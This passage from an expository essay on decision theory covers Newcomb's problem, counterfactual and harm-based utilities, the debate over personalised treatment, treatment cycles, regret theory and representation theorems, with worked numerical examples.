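Sjölander works out how strongly a change in the agent must influence the forecast before one-boxing wins. Let x be the small prize and z the large one. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing forecast when a policy-maker makes everybody follow CDT instead of EDT. If agents' estimates are correct and the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing, the average payoffs are:

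- Under CDT: x + z × (1 − the probability of a two-boxing forecast under CDT)
- Under EDT: z × (1 − the probability of a two-boxing forecast under EDT)

CDT's expected payoff minus EDT's is x − zΔ, so CDT does better when Δ is less than x/z, which is 0.001 with the usual prizes. If the predictor relies only on facts such as age and education, which a new decision theory would not change, Δ is zero and a CDT agent earns $1,000 more on average, however good the predictor's record. If the choice of theory sets R in the running model, Δ is 0.98 and an EDT agent earns $979,000 more on average. The agent cannot tell which case applies from the predictor's record alone.

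Sjölander also considers theories that tell agents to randomise. In one example, a predictor simulates the agent twice, with independent random choices, and leaves the box empty only if both simulations take both boxes. An agent that takes both boxes with probability p finds an empty box with probability p². Its expected payoff is $1,000p + $1,000,000(1 − p²), which is highest when p is 0.0005. The expected gain over always taking one box is then 25 cents.

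In August 2026, Neal approached the same question by asking how a predictor could actually work. A feasible predictor could sort participants into categories, such as people with a college education and high blood pressure, and predict the more common choice in each. Thinking hard in front of the boxes does not move anyone into a different category, so Neal recommends two-boxing. He gives the corresponding advice for the prisoner's dilemma and voting in large elections, under the assumptions philosophers usually make about those cases.

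Neal argues that the predictor could make near-perfect forecasts only by simulating each participant's thoughts. If consciousness depends on how a system functions rather than what it is made of, the simulation is conscious too, and a participant cannot tell whether they are the original. A simulated participant who takes one box causes the predictor to fill the real box.

The possibility of being the simulation gives the participant a causal reason to one-box. Let s be the probability the participant assigns to being the simulation, and assume that both versions want the real participant to get the money. Taking one box gains $1,000,000 with probability s and loses $1,000 with probability 1 − s, so it is better whenever s is above 1 in 1,001. If there were one simulation and the participant could not tell which version they were, s would be 1/2. The intervention is on an ordinary act, but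 the participant does not know whether the act comes before or after the forecast.

### A good policy and a good act

A two-boxer can accept every calculation about policies and still take both boxes, because the best policy to adopt before the forecast may not lead to the better act after it. Barnett reports in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* that James Joyce sees no inconsistency in endorsing both the one-boxing disposition and the two-boxing act.

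Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the related complaint that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, just as one could invent a predictor who rewards people for always choosing the alphabetically first option. They answer that the alphabetical predictor would reward a particular way of making decisions, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to the decision itself, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. This is a good answer to the charge of unfairness, but Joyce's reply does not depend on that charge. Barnett accepts Joyce's criticism of the argument that one-boxers are richer but still favours one-boxing, reasoning that an agent should count the effects of being the kind of agent that makes a given choice.

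Joyce's position requires an agent to change its mind without learning anything new about the payoffs. Soares and Fallenstein consider a CDT agent that will soon play the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Before the copying, it would rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy would inherit the change. If it can rewrite itself only after the copying, it refuses, because the change would no longer affect the copy. A causal decision theorist can answer that the theory's advice should change because the agent's influence has changed.

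Intervening on a policy is harder to defend in cases where the agent observes something before it acts. Kocurek counts one-boxing in transparent Newcomb as one of FDT's two main problems, because the agent gives up $1,000 while looking at a full box. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that pays after seeing tails loses $100, and its only reason for paying is the $10,000 it would have received if the coin had landed heads.

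## Utilities that compare outcomes across possible worlds

Ordinary expected utility depends on what an act leads to, not on what another act would have led to. Some people's values depend on both. A doctor may think it worse to kill a patient with a new drug than to let the patient die of the disease. An investor may mind a loss more if the alternative would have paid well. A utility function can represent such values, but the best act may then depend on the joint distribution of potential outcomes.

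### Counterfactual utilities

Take two acts, 0 and 1, with potential outcomes Y_0 and Y_1. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, distinguish two kinds of utility function, in which the letter u stands for utility and not for a context:

- A standard utility, u(d; y_d), depends on the act d and the outcome it leads to.
- A *counterfactual utility*, u(d; y0, y1), depends on the act and on both potential outcomes.

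The expected value of a counterfactual utility is:

- the sum over all pairs (y0, y1) of Pr(Y_0 = y0 and Y_1 = y1) × u(d; y0, y1)

Both an SCM and Lewis's dependency hypotheses can supply the cross-world probability in this formula, so a causal decision theorist can use the formula by counting "died of a drug, but would have lived without it" as an outcome. The expected value may then depend on parts of the joint distribution that experiments do not determine, whereas those parts cancel out for a standard utility.

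Harm is the most common example. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) measures it against a default action, and the choice of default can change the result. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient dies of an allergic reaction to the treatment. The harm is zero if the default is the treatment in the guidelines, but positive if the default is no treatment.

Li and Pearl (2019), in *Unit Selection Based on Counterfactual Logic*, apply the idea to choosing whom to encourage. They sort people into the same four response types that Balke and Pearl used for Bob. Suppose a company can offer a $20 discount to customers who might leave, and each customer who stays is worth $100:

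| Type | Stays with the offer | Stays without it | Value of making the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complier | Yes | No | $80 |
| Always-taker | Yes | Yes | −$20 |
| Never-taker | No | No | $0 |
| Defier | No | Yes | −$100 |

Companies usually run an A/B test, making the offer to a random part of a sample and comparing the results. Li and Pearl later objected, in *Unit Selection* (2022), that this does not properly handle the counterfactual side of the problem. For the values in the table, however, an A/B test is enough. If 70% of customers stay with the offer and 50% without it, the offer is worth 0.7 × $80 − 0.5 × $100 = $6 per customer, whatever the mix of types.

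Now suppose the company considers it especially bad to drive a customer away and counts each defier as a loss of $150. The offer is then worth $6 minus $50 times the share of defiers. That share could be anything from 0 to 30%, so the offer's value is between −$9 and $6, and the company cannot tell from the test whether to make the offer.

A test is enough when the values for compliers and defiers add up to the same total as the values for always-takers and never-takers. In the table both sums are −$20, so the mix of types cancels out. With the larger penalty, the sum for compliers and defiers is −$70, so the mix matters.

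### Russian roulette

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, show that the resulting advice can be odd. In their example, a player has to play Russian roulette but can choose between two guns, each with one bullet. The usual gun has six chambers and the other has seven, so the player's chances of surviving are 5/6 and 6/7. To represent the principle "first, do no harm", they score a switch to the safer gun at +0.5 if it saves the player's life and −1 if it kills a player who would otherwise have lived.

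| The player would survive | Score for switching | Probability if the outcomes are independent | Probability if everyone who survives the riskier gun also survives the safer one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both guns | 0 | 30/42 | 35/42 |
| Only the safer gun | +0.5 | 6/42 | 1/42 |
| Only the riskier gun | −1 | 5/42 | 0 |
| Neither gun | 0 | 1/42 | 6/42 |
| **Expected score** | | **−1/21** | **+1/84** |

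If the outcomes are independent, the player should keep the riskier gun. If everyone who survives the riskier gun also survives the safer one, the player should switch. Each gun has the same chance of survival in both cases.

Two SCMs produce these distributions. In one, each gun has its own exogenous variable for the position of its cylinder. In the other, a single random number between 0 and 1 controls both guns. The riskier gun fires a bullet if the number is below 1/6, and the safer one does if it is below 1/7. No experiment in which each player uses one gun could distinguish the models. If h is the probability that a player would survive the riskier gun but not the safer one, switching scores 1/84 − h/2, so it is worthwhile only if h is below 1/42.

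The advice also depends on which gun is the status quo. Suppose the outcomes are independent and the player already has the safer gun. Switching to the riskier one scores 0.5 × 5/42 − 6/42 = −1/12, so under this rule, players should keep whichever gun they have.

### Averaging before comparing

Gelman and Mikhaeil want to keep the principle of doing no harm without having to recommend the riskier gun. They propose *stochastic potential outcomes*, which give each player a chance of surviving each gun instead of a fixed fact about whether they would survive. They average over the spin before comparing the guns. Switching guns raises every player's chance of survival from 5/6 to 6/7, so it scores 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84. This matches the score for the shared random number, but the calculation uses no joint distribution.

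The order of calculation seems reasonable for the guns, because the spin has nothing to do with the player. Gelman and Mikhaeil contrast the guns with a treatment for snakebite. The current antidote fails in the 1/6 of people who have a certain genetic condition, and a new one fails in the 1/7 who have a different, independent condition. The joint probabilities match those of the independent guns, but here switching would kill particular people whom the old antidote would have saved. Each patient's outcome under each antidote is fixed, so the switch scores −1/21.

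Some cases fall in between. Gelman and Mikhaeil imagine a company that will lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, unless it makes a change that will cause it to lose those whose numbers are divisible by 7 instead. Each customer's number is fixed, but the company can't learn anything relevant about the customer from it, so averaging first may still make sense. The right order therefore depends partly on why one objects to harm. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) points out that Gelman and Mikhaeil treat the two guns' outcomes as independent whether the spin is truly random or merely unknown, and makes the same assumption in its own account of chancy counterfactuals.

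Koch and colleagues object that a rule for life and death does not determine a rule for chances. Let p0 and p1 be the chances of surviving the riskier and the safer gun. These two formulas agree whenever both chances are 0 or 1:

- 0.5 × (p1 − p0) if p1 is higher, and p1 − p0 if it is lower
- 0.5 × (1 − p0) × p1 − p0 × (1 − p1)

With the actual chances, the formulas give 1/84 and −1/21. Somebody who starts from a table of scores has to choose between them.

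They also point out that the proposal loses the asymmetry it was meant to keep when everyone has the same chances. The formula that gives 1/84 then always favours the option with the higher chance of survival, as a standard utility would. The asymmetry remains when people's chances differ. Suppose a treatment raises the chance of survival from 50% to 90% for half the patients and lowers it from 90% to 60% for the rest. Average survival rises by 5 percentage points, but the score is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.05, which favours the status quo.

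### The dispute over personalised treatment

In *Personalized decision making*, Mueller and Pearl (2023) defend the use of counterfactuals in medicine. They imagine a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug may have no effect on who dies, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. If it also relieves pain, Mueller and Pearl expect everyone to want it in the first case but many people to refuse it in the second.

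In either case, a patient with no other information has a 10% risk of death with or without the drug. Someone who cares only about survival and pain should therefore take it in both cases. The two cases differ for a patient who thinks it worse to die of the drug than of the disease, or who has evidence about how the drug would affect them personally. Mueller and Pearl give the example of a patient whose cousin died after taking the drug.

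Their main example combines a trial with a survey of people who were free to choose:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Survive if everyone takes the drug | 49% | 49% |
| Survive if nobody takes the drug | 21% | 21% |
| Choose to take the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Survive among those who choose it | 70% | 27% |
| Survive among those who avoid it | 70% | 70% |

The trial alone shows no difference between men and women, but the survey reveals one. For men, the reasoning goes as follows:

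- Men who choose the drug and survive make up 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of all men. Only 49% would survive if every man took it, so those who avoid the drug would all die if they took it.
- Men who avoid the drug and survive make up 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of all men. Only 21% would survive if no man took it, so those who choose the drug would all die without it.
- The drug therefore saves 49% of men and kills 21%.

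The same method shows that the drug saves about 28% of women and kills none. Mueller and Pearl conclude that women should take it without hesitation, but that men face a difficult decision.

In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) call this approach "dangerously misguided". They object that nobody can observe the effect of a treatment on an individual. The trial alone is compatible with any level of harm between 0 and 21%, with the benefit always 28 percentage points higher. The survey of men narrows the harm to a single figure only because its numbers lie exactly at the limit of what is possible. With other survey results that Dawid and Senn consider, the harm could be anywhere from 0 to 12%.

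Combining the data also requires the people in the trial and the survey to be alike. Dawid and Senn doubt that this is realistic. They cite an arthritis study with two nearly identical parts, in which the results for patients on the same drug differed between the parts.

Their ethical objection would apply even if everybody knew the joint distribution. Suppose a doctor gives harm three times the weight of benefit. Since 3 × 21% is more than 49%, the doctor leaves men untreated, and 21% survive instead of 49%. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, likewise warn that more people will generally die under a counterfactual policy. Somebody who thinks that survival is not all that matters can still defend the doctor's choice, but it results in 28 more deaths for every 100 men.

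The survey is more useful if the doctor also asks each man what he would choose. Those who want the drug need it to survive, and those who don't want it would die if they took it. If every man gets what he chooses, 70% survive. As in the casino, an inclination is evidence about which act is better, and a standard utility is enough to use it. Women should all take the drug, because only about 40% of them survive when they choose for themselves.

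In a *Rejoinder* (2024) to Mueller and Pearl, Sarvet and Stensrud argue that the original comparison was unfair because only the counterfactual analysis used the survey. They prove that under Mueller and Pearl's own minimal assumptions, if both approaches use the available data, the two always agree about whether there is harm.

Even so, the joint distribution can help someone with a standard utility decide what to research. A perfect test for who would benefit from the drug would raise survival among men from 49% to 70%. It would not change survival among women, because the drug kills none of them.

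### A cycle of treatments

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, describe a problem that better data would not solve. They imagine three options for a patient with latent tuberculosis, and rank the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 6 (best):

| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Death (1), probability 1/6 | Latent tuberculosis (4), probability 5/6 |
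| Strong antibiotics | Extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), probability 1/2 | Cure with side effects (5), probability 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics | Less resistant tuberculosis (3), probability 5/6 | Cure without side effects (6), probability 1/6 |

A doctor switches to a new option if it would benefit at least as many patients as it would harm:

- Strong antibiotics would benefit between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients, compared with no treatment.
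- Weak antibiotics would benefit between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients, compared with strong ones.
- No treatment would benefit between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients, compared with weak antibiotics.

The doctor therefore switches from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak antibiotics, even though the same rule ranks weak antibiotics below no treatment. This pattern holds for every joint distribution, apart from ties in extreme cases.

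The cycle arises because the rule counts how many patients benefit and ignores how much. Saving one patient in six from death counts the same as sparing one in six some side effects. Giving harm more than twice the weight of benefit would stop the doctor from making either switch. But the doctor would then stay with strong antibiotics or no treatment, whichever they started with.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer to give each outcome a number and compare the averages. This can't produce a cycle, but the ranking depends on the numbers chosen. If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics come first with an average of 6, and no treatment comes last with about 4.2. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order reverses.

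### Axioms for whole vectors of outcomes

Cycles matter because they violate one of the standard conditions for rational preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent's preferences between lotteries maximise the expected value of some utility function exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness*: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- *Transitivity*: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
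- *Independence*: if p is better than q, then mixing p with r gives something better than mixing q with r in the same proportions.
- *Continuity*: if p is better than q and q is better than r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q, and some other mixture is worse.

Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest that utilities which depend on unrealised outcomes violate these axioms. Koch and colleagues reply that this depends on how the lotteries are defined, and they define theirs over the act together with the whole vector of potential outcomes. The original theorem applies directly to these lotteries, so preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when they maximise the expected value of a counterfactual utility.

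One of their examples has three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes: a pays 2, 4 or 9, b pays 1, 6 or 8, and c pays 3, 5 or 7. The agent wants only to get more than the option it turned down would have paid. If the draws are independent, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each with probability 5/9, so the agent's preferences form a cycle.

These preferences form a cycle only when treated as a ranking of three lotteries. For this agent, "a when the alternative was b" is worth 5/9, while "a when the alternative was c" is a different prospect, worth 4/9. There are six such prospects, three worth 5/9 and three worth 4/9, and ranking them by value produces no cycle.

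A fifth axiom separates standard utilities from the rest by requiring the agent to be indifferent between two prospects that have the same act, background facts and distribution of realised outcomes, whatever the other act would have led to. Koch and colleagues prove that agents who satisfy all five axioms have standard utilities, so anyone who accepts the first four but rejects counterfactual utilities has to defend the fifth.

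They also show that Gelman and Mikhaeil's proposal can violate independence. Suppose everyone receives a treatment that saves everybody in population P and kills everybody in population Q. If treating people has value only when it raises their chance of survival, treating P scores 0.5 and treating Q scores 0. Now take a mixture of 40% P and 60% Q. The chance of survival is 40% with the treatment and 60% without it, so the treatment scores 0, the same as for Q. But because P scores higher than Q, independence requires the mixture to be better than Q.

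### Back to ordinary options

People usually choose between options, not between vectors of potential outcomes. Koch and colleagues describe two *projections* that turn the larger ranking into a ranking of ordinary lotteries. The menu-dependent projection compares each option only with the others on offer, so it allows cycles like those in the tuberculosis example. The context-dependent projection fixes a full list of options in advance and compares each option with everything on the list, including options that are currently unavailable. This always produces a transitive ranking of the options on that list.

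For the tuberculosis treatments, suppose the outcomes are independent and each option's score is the average number of alternatives it would beat. The scores are 1.11 for no treatment, 1.00 for strong antibiotics and 0.89 for weak antibiotics. The cycle is gone, but strong antibiotics now rank below no treatment, although they would give 7/12 of patients a better outcome. This ranking depends on including weak antibiotics in the comparison, even if the pharmacy has run out of them.

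### Regret and the Allais paradox

Counterfactual utilities can also describe how people choose. Koch and colleagues discuss a version of the Allais paradox that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested. Most people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but most also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000.

No standard utility of money fits both choices. If $0 has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that the utility of $3,000 is more than 0.8 times that of $4,000, and the second implies that it is less than 0.8 times.

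Regret theory explains the pattern by adding a comparison with the option the person turned down. In David Bell's formula, utility is the money received plus 1 − e^(−λr), where r is how much more the person got than the other option would have paid. Koch and colleagues show that this fits both choices if λ is at least 0.003 and the lotteries are independent. But at λ = 0.003, someone who gets nothing and misses out on $4,000 feels as bad as if they had lost about $163,000.

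A gentler formula also works. Suppose we measure one option's advantage over the other as the difference in thousands of dollars, raised to the power 1.5. Differences of $1,000, $3,000 and $4,000 then count as 1, 5.2 and 8.

- Between the certain $3,000 and the 80% chance of $4,000, the certain option is ahead by $3,000 with probability 0.2 and behind by $1,000 with probability 0.8. It wins by 1.04 to 0.8.
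- Between the 20% chance of $4,000 and the 25% chance of $3,000, the $4,000 lottery is ahead by $4,000 with probability 0.15, ahead by $1,000 with probability 0.05, and behind by $3,000 with probability 0.2. It wins by 1.25 to 1.04.

The explanation depends on the joint distribution. Suppose a single draw first gives everybody a 25% chance to play, and those who play then choose between a certain $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000. The overall chances are still 25% and 20%, but the $3,000 lottery now pays $3,000 more with probability 0.05 and $1,000 less with probability 0.2. The comparison favors it by 0.26 to 0.2, so the paradox disappears. Regret therefore explains the usual choices only if people think of the lotteries as separate draws, or at least don't think of them as sharing this one.

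### Utilities that data can identify

In earlier work, Koch and Imai proved that data can identify the expected value of a counterfactual utility in every population exactly when the utility is *additive*. This means that it is a sum of terms, each of which depends on only one potential outcome. For two acts:

- u(d; y0, y1) = v0(d; y0) + v1(d; y1)

The expected value then depends only on the separate distributions of Y_0 and Y_1, which a trial can estimate. Koch and colleagues show that the corresponding axiom requires indifference to how the potential outcomes are correlated. An agent with such a utility may care what the other act would have led to, but not whether the same people would do well under both.

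In a choice between two acts, additive utilities add little. The advantage of act 1 over act 0 is:

- [v1(1; y1) − v1(0; y1)] + [v0(1; y0) − v0(0; y0)]

One bracket depends only on y1 and the other only on y0, so we can define a standard utility that always recommends the same act as the original utility. It gives act 1 the value of the y1 bracket and act 0 the negative of the y0 bracket. The company that counts a defier as a loss of $100 could use a standard utility of this kind. The score in the roulette example is not additive, so its expected value depends on facts that no trial can reveal.

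With three acts, an additive utility can make the ranking of two acts depend on the third. Suppose a always wins, b wins half the time, and c wins with some probability that the agent knows. The agent values b at 1 if it wins, but values a at 1 only if c would have lost. If c has a 25% chance of winning, a is worth 0.75 and b is worth 0.5, so the agent prefers a. If c has a 75% chance, a is worth only 0.25, so the agent prefers b. No standard utility reverses the order of a and b when only c changes. To calculate these values, the agent needs only each act's separate chance of winning.

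When utilities are not additive, one can calculate the range of possible values and judge each act by its worst case. In the roulette example, switching to the safer gun scores between −5/84 and +1/84, so a player using this method would keep the riskier gun.

### Inferring a causal model from choices

Koch and colleagues start with the probabilities of potential outcomes and ask what an agent values. Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making*, instead start with an agent's preferences between interventions and work out what it believes about causes.

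In one example, the Federal Reserve sets the interest rate. A high rate keeps inflation low, but it also lowers employment if growth is low. High employment adds 2 to utility and high inflation subtracts 1. A high rate therefore has utility 2 if growth is high and 0 if it is low, while a low rate has utility 1 either way. The Fed should choose a high rate if it thinks high growth is more than 50% likely. It would do even better with a conditional intervention that sets a high rate only if growth is high.

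We can infer the equations from the Fed's preferences by looking for interventions it considers redundant. Suppose it is indifferent between setting a high rate and setting a high rate while also forcing inflation to be low. This suggests it expects a high rate to keep inflation low anyway. Halpern and Piermont give five axioms for such preferences. One requires that setting a variable to its actual value changes nothing, and another rules out loops of influence. An agent's preferences satisfy all five exactly when some acyclic SCM, together with a probability distribution over contexts and a utility function, accounts for them.

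The equations are not always unique. If the agent doesn't care whether a variable is 1 or 2, its choices may not reveal which value it expects. Halpern and Piermont add a stronger axiom that rules out such cases, at least for contexts that matter to the agent's choices.

Their utility function applies to a complete setting of the variables, including the exogenous ones. Since the context determines what both guns would do, the do-no-harm score from Russian roulette fits this framework too. But if we double the utilities in one context and reduce its probability to compensate, the agent's choices stay the same. So an observer who sees a player refuse the safer gun can't tell whether the player thinks harm is likely or strongly dislikes it. Koch and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by also asking the agent to compare policies across different populations, which people rarely have to do.

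### Coherence and good advice

Preferences can satisfy every axiom on the larger space and still cost the agent money. Suppose the agent with the three lotteries holds a and treats each trade as a separate choice between two options. It will pay a cent to swap a for c, another to swap c for b, and a third to swap b for a. It then has the lottery it started with and three cents less. Koch and colleagues can answer that the agent never contradicted itself, because each trade was a choice in a different context. This is a good defence of the agent's consistency, but it doesn't give the agent a good reason to make these trades.

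They also argue that advice that seems absurd for one decision can be sensible for another. Suppose a judge must either release a defendant or impose cash bail, and the chance of no new arrest is 5/6 with release and 6/7 with bail. If the potential outcomes are independent, bail prevents a new arrest for 6/42 of defendants and causes one for 5/42. A judge more concerned about harm done by the state may prefer release. That preference seems reasonable, but release also has the higher expected utility under a standard utility that penalizes bail by more than 1/42 of the value of avoiding an arrest.

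Koch and colleagues leave the choice of utility function to the decision maker and think a statistician should only work out which decision is best under it. This is harder to accept when a doctor decides for somebody else. A snakebite patient who knows nothing about their own genes and only wants to live has a 6/7 chance of survival with the new antidote and a 5/6 chance with the old one, regardless of how the two genetic conditions are correlated.
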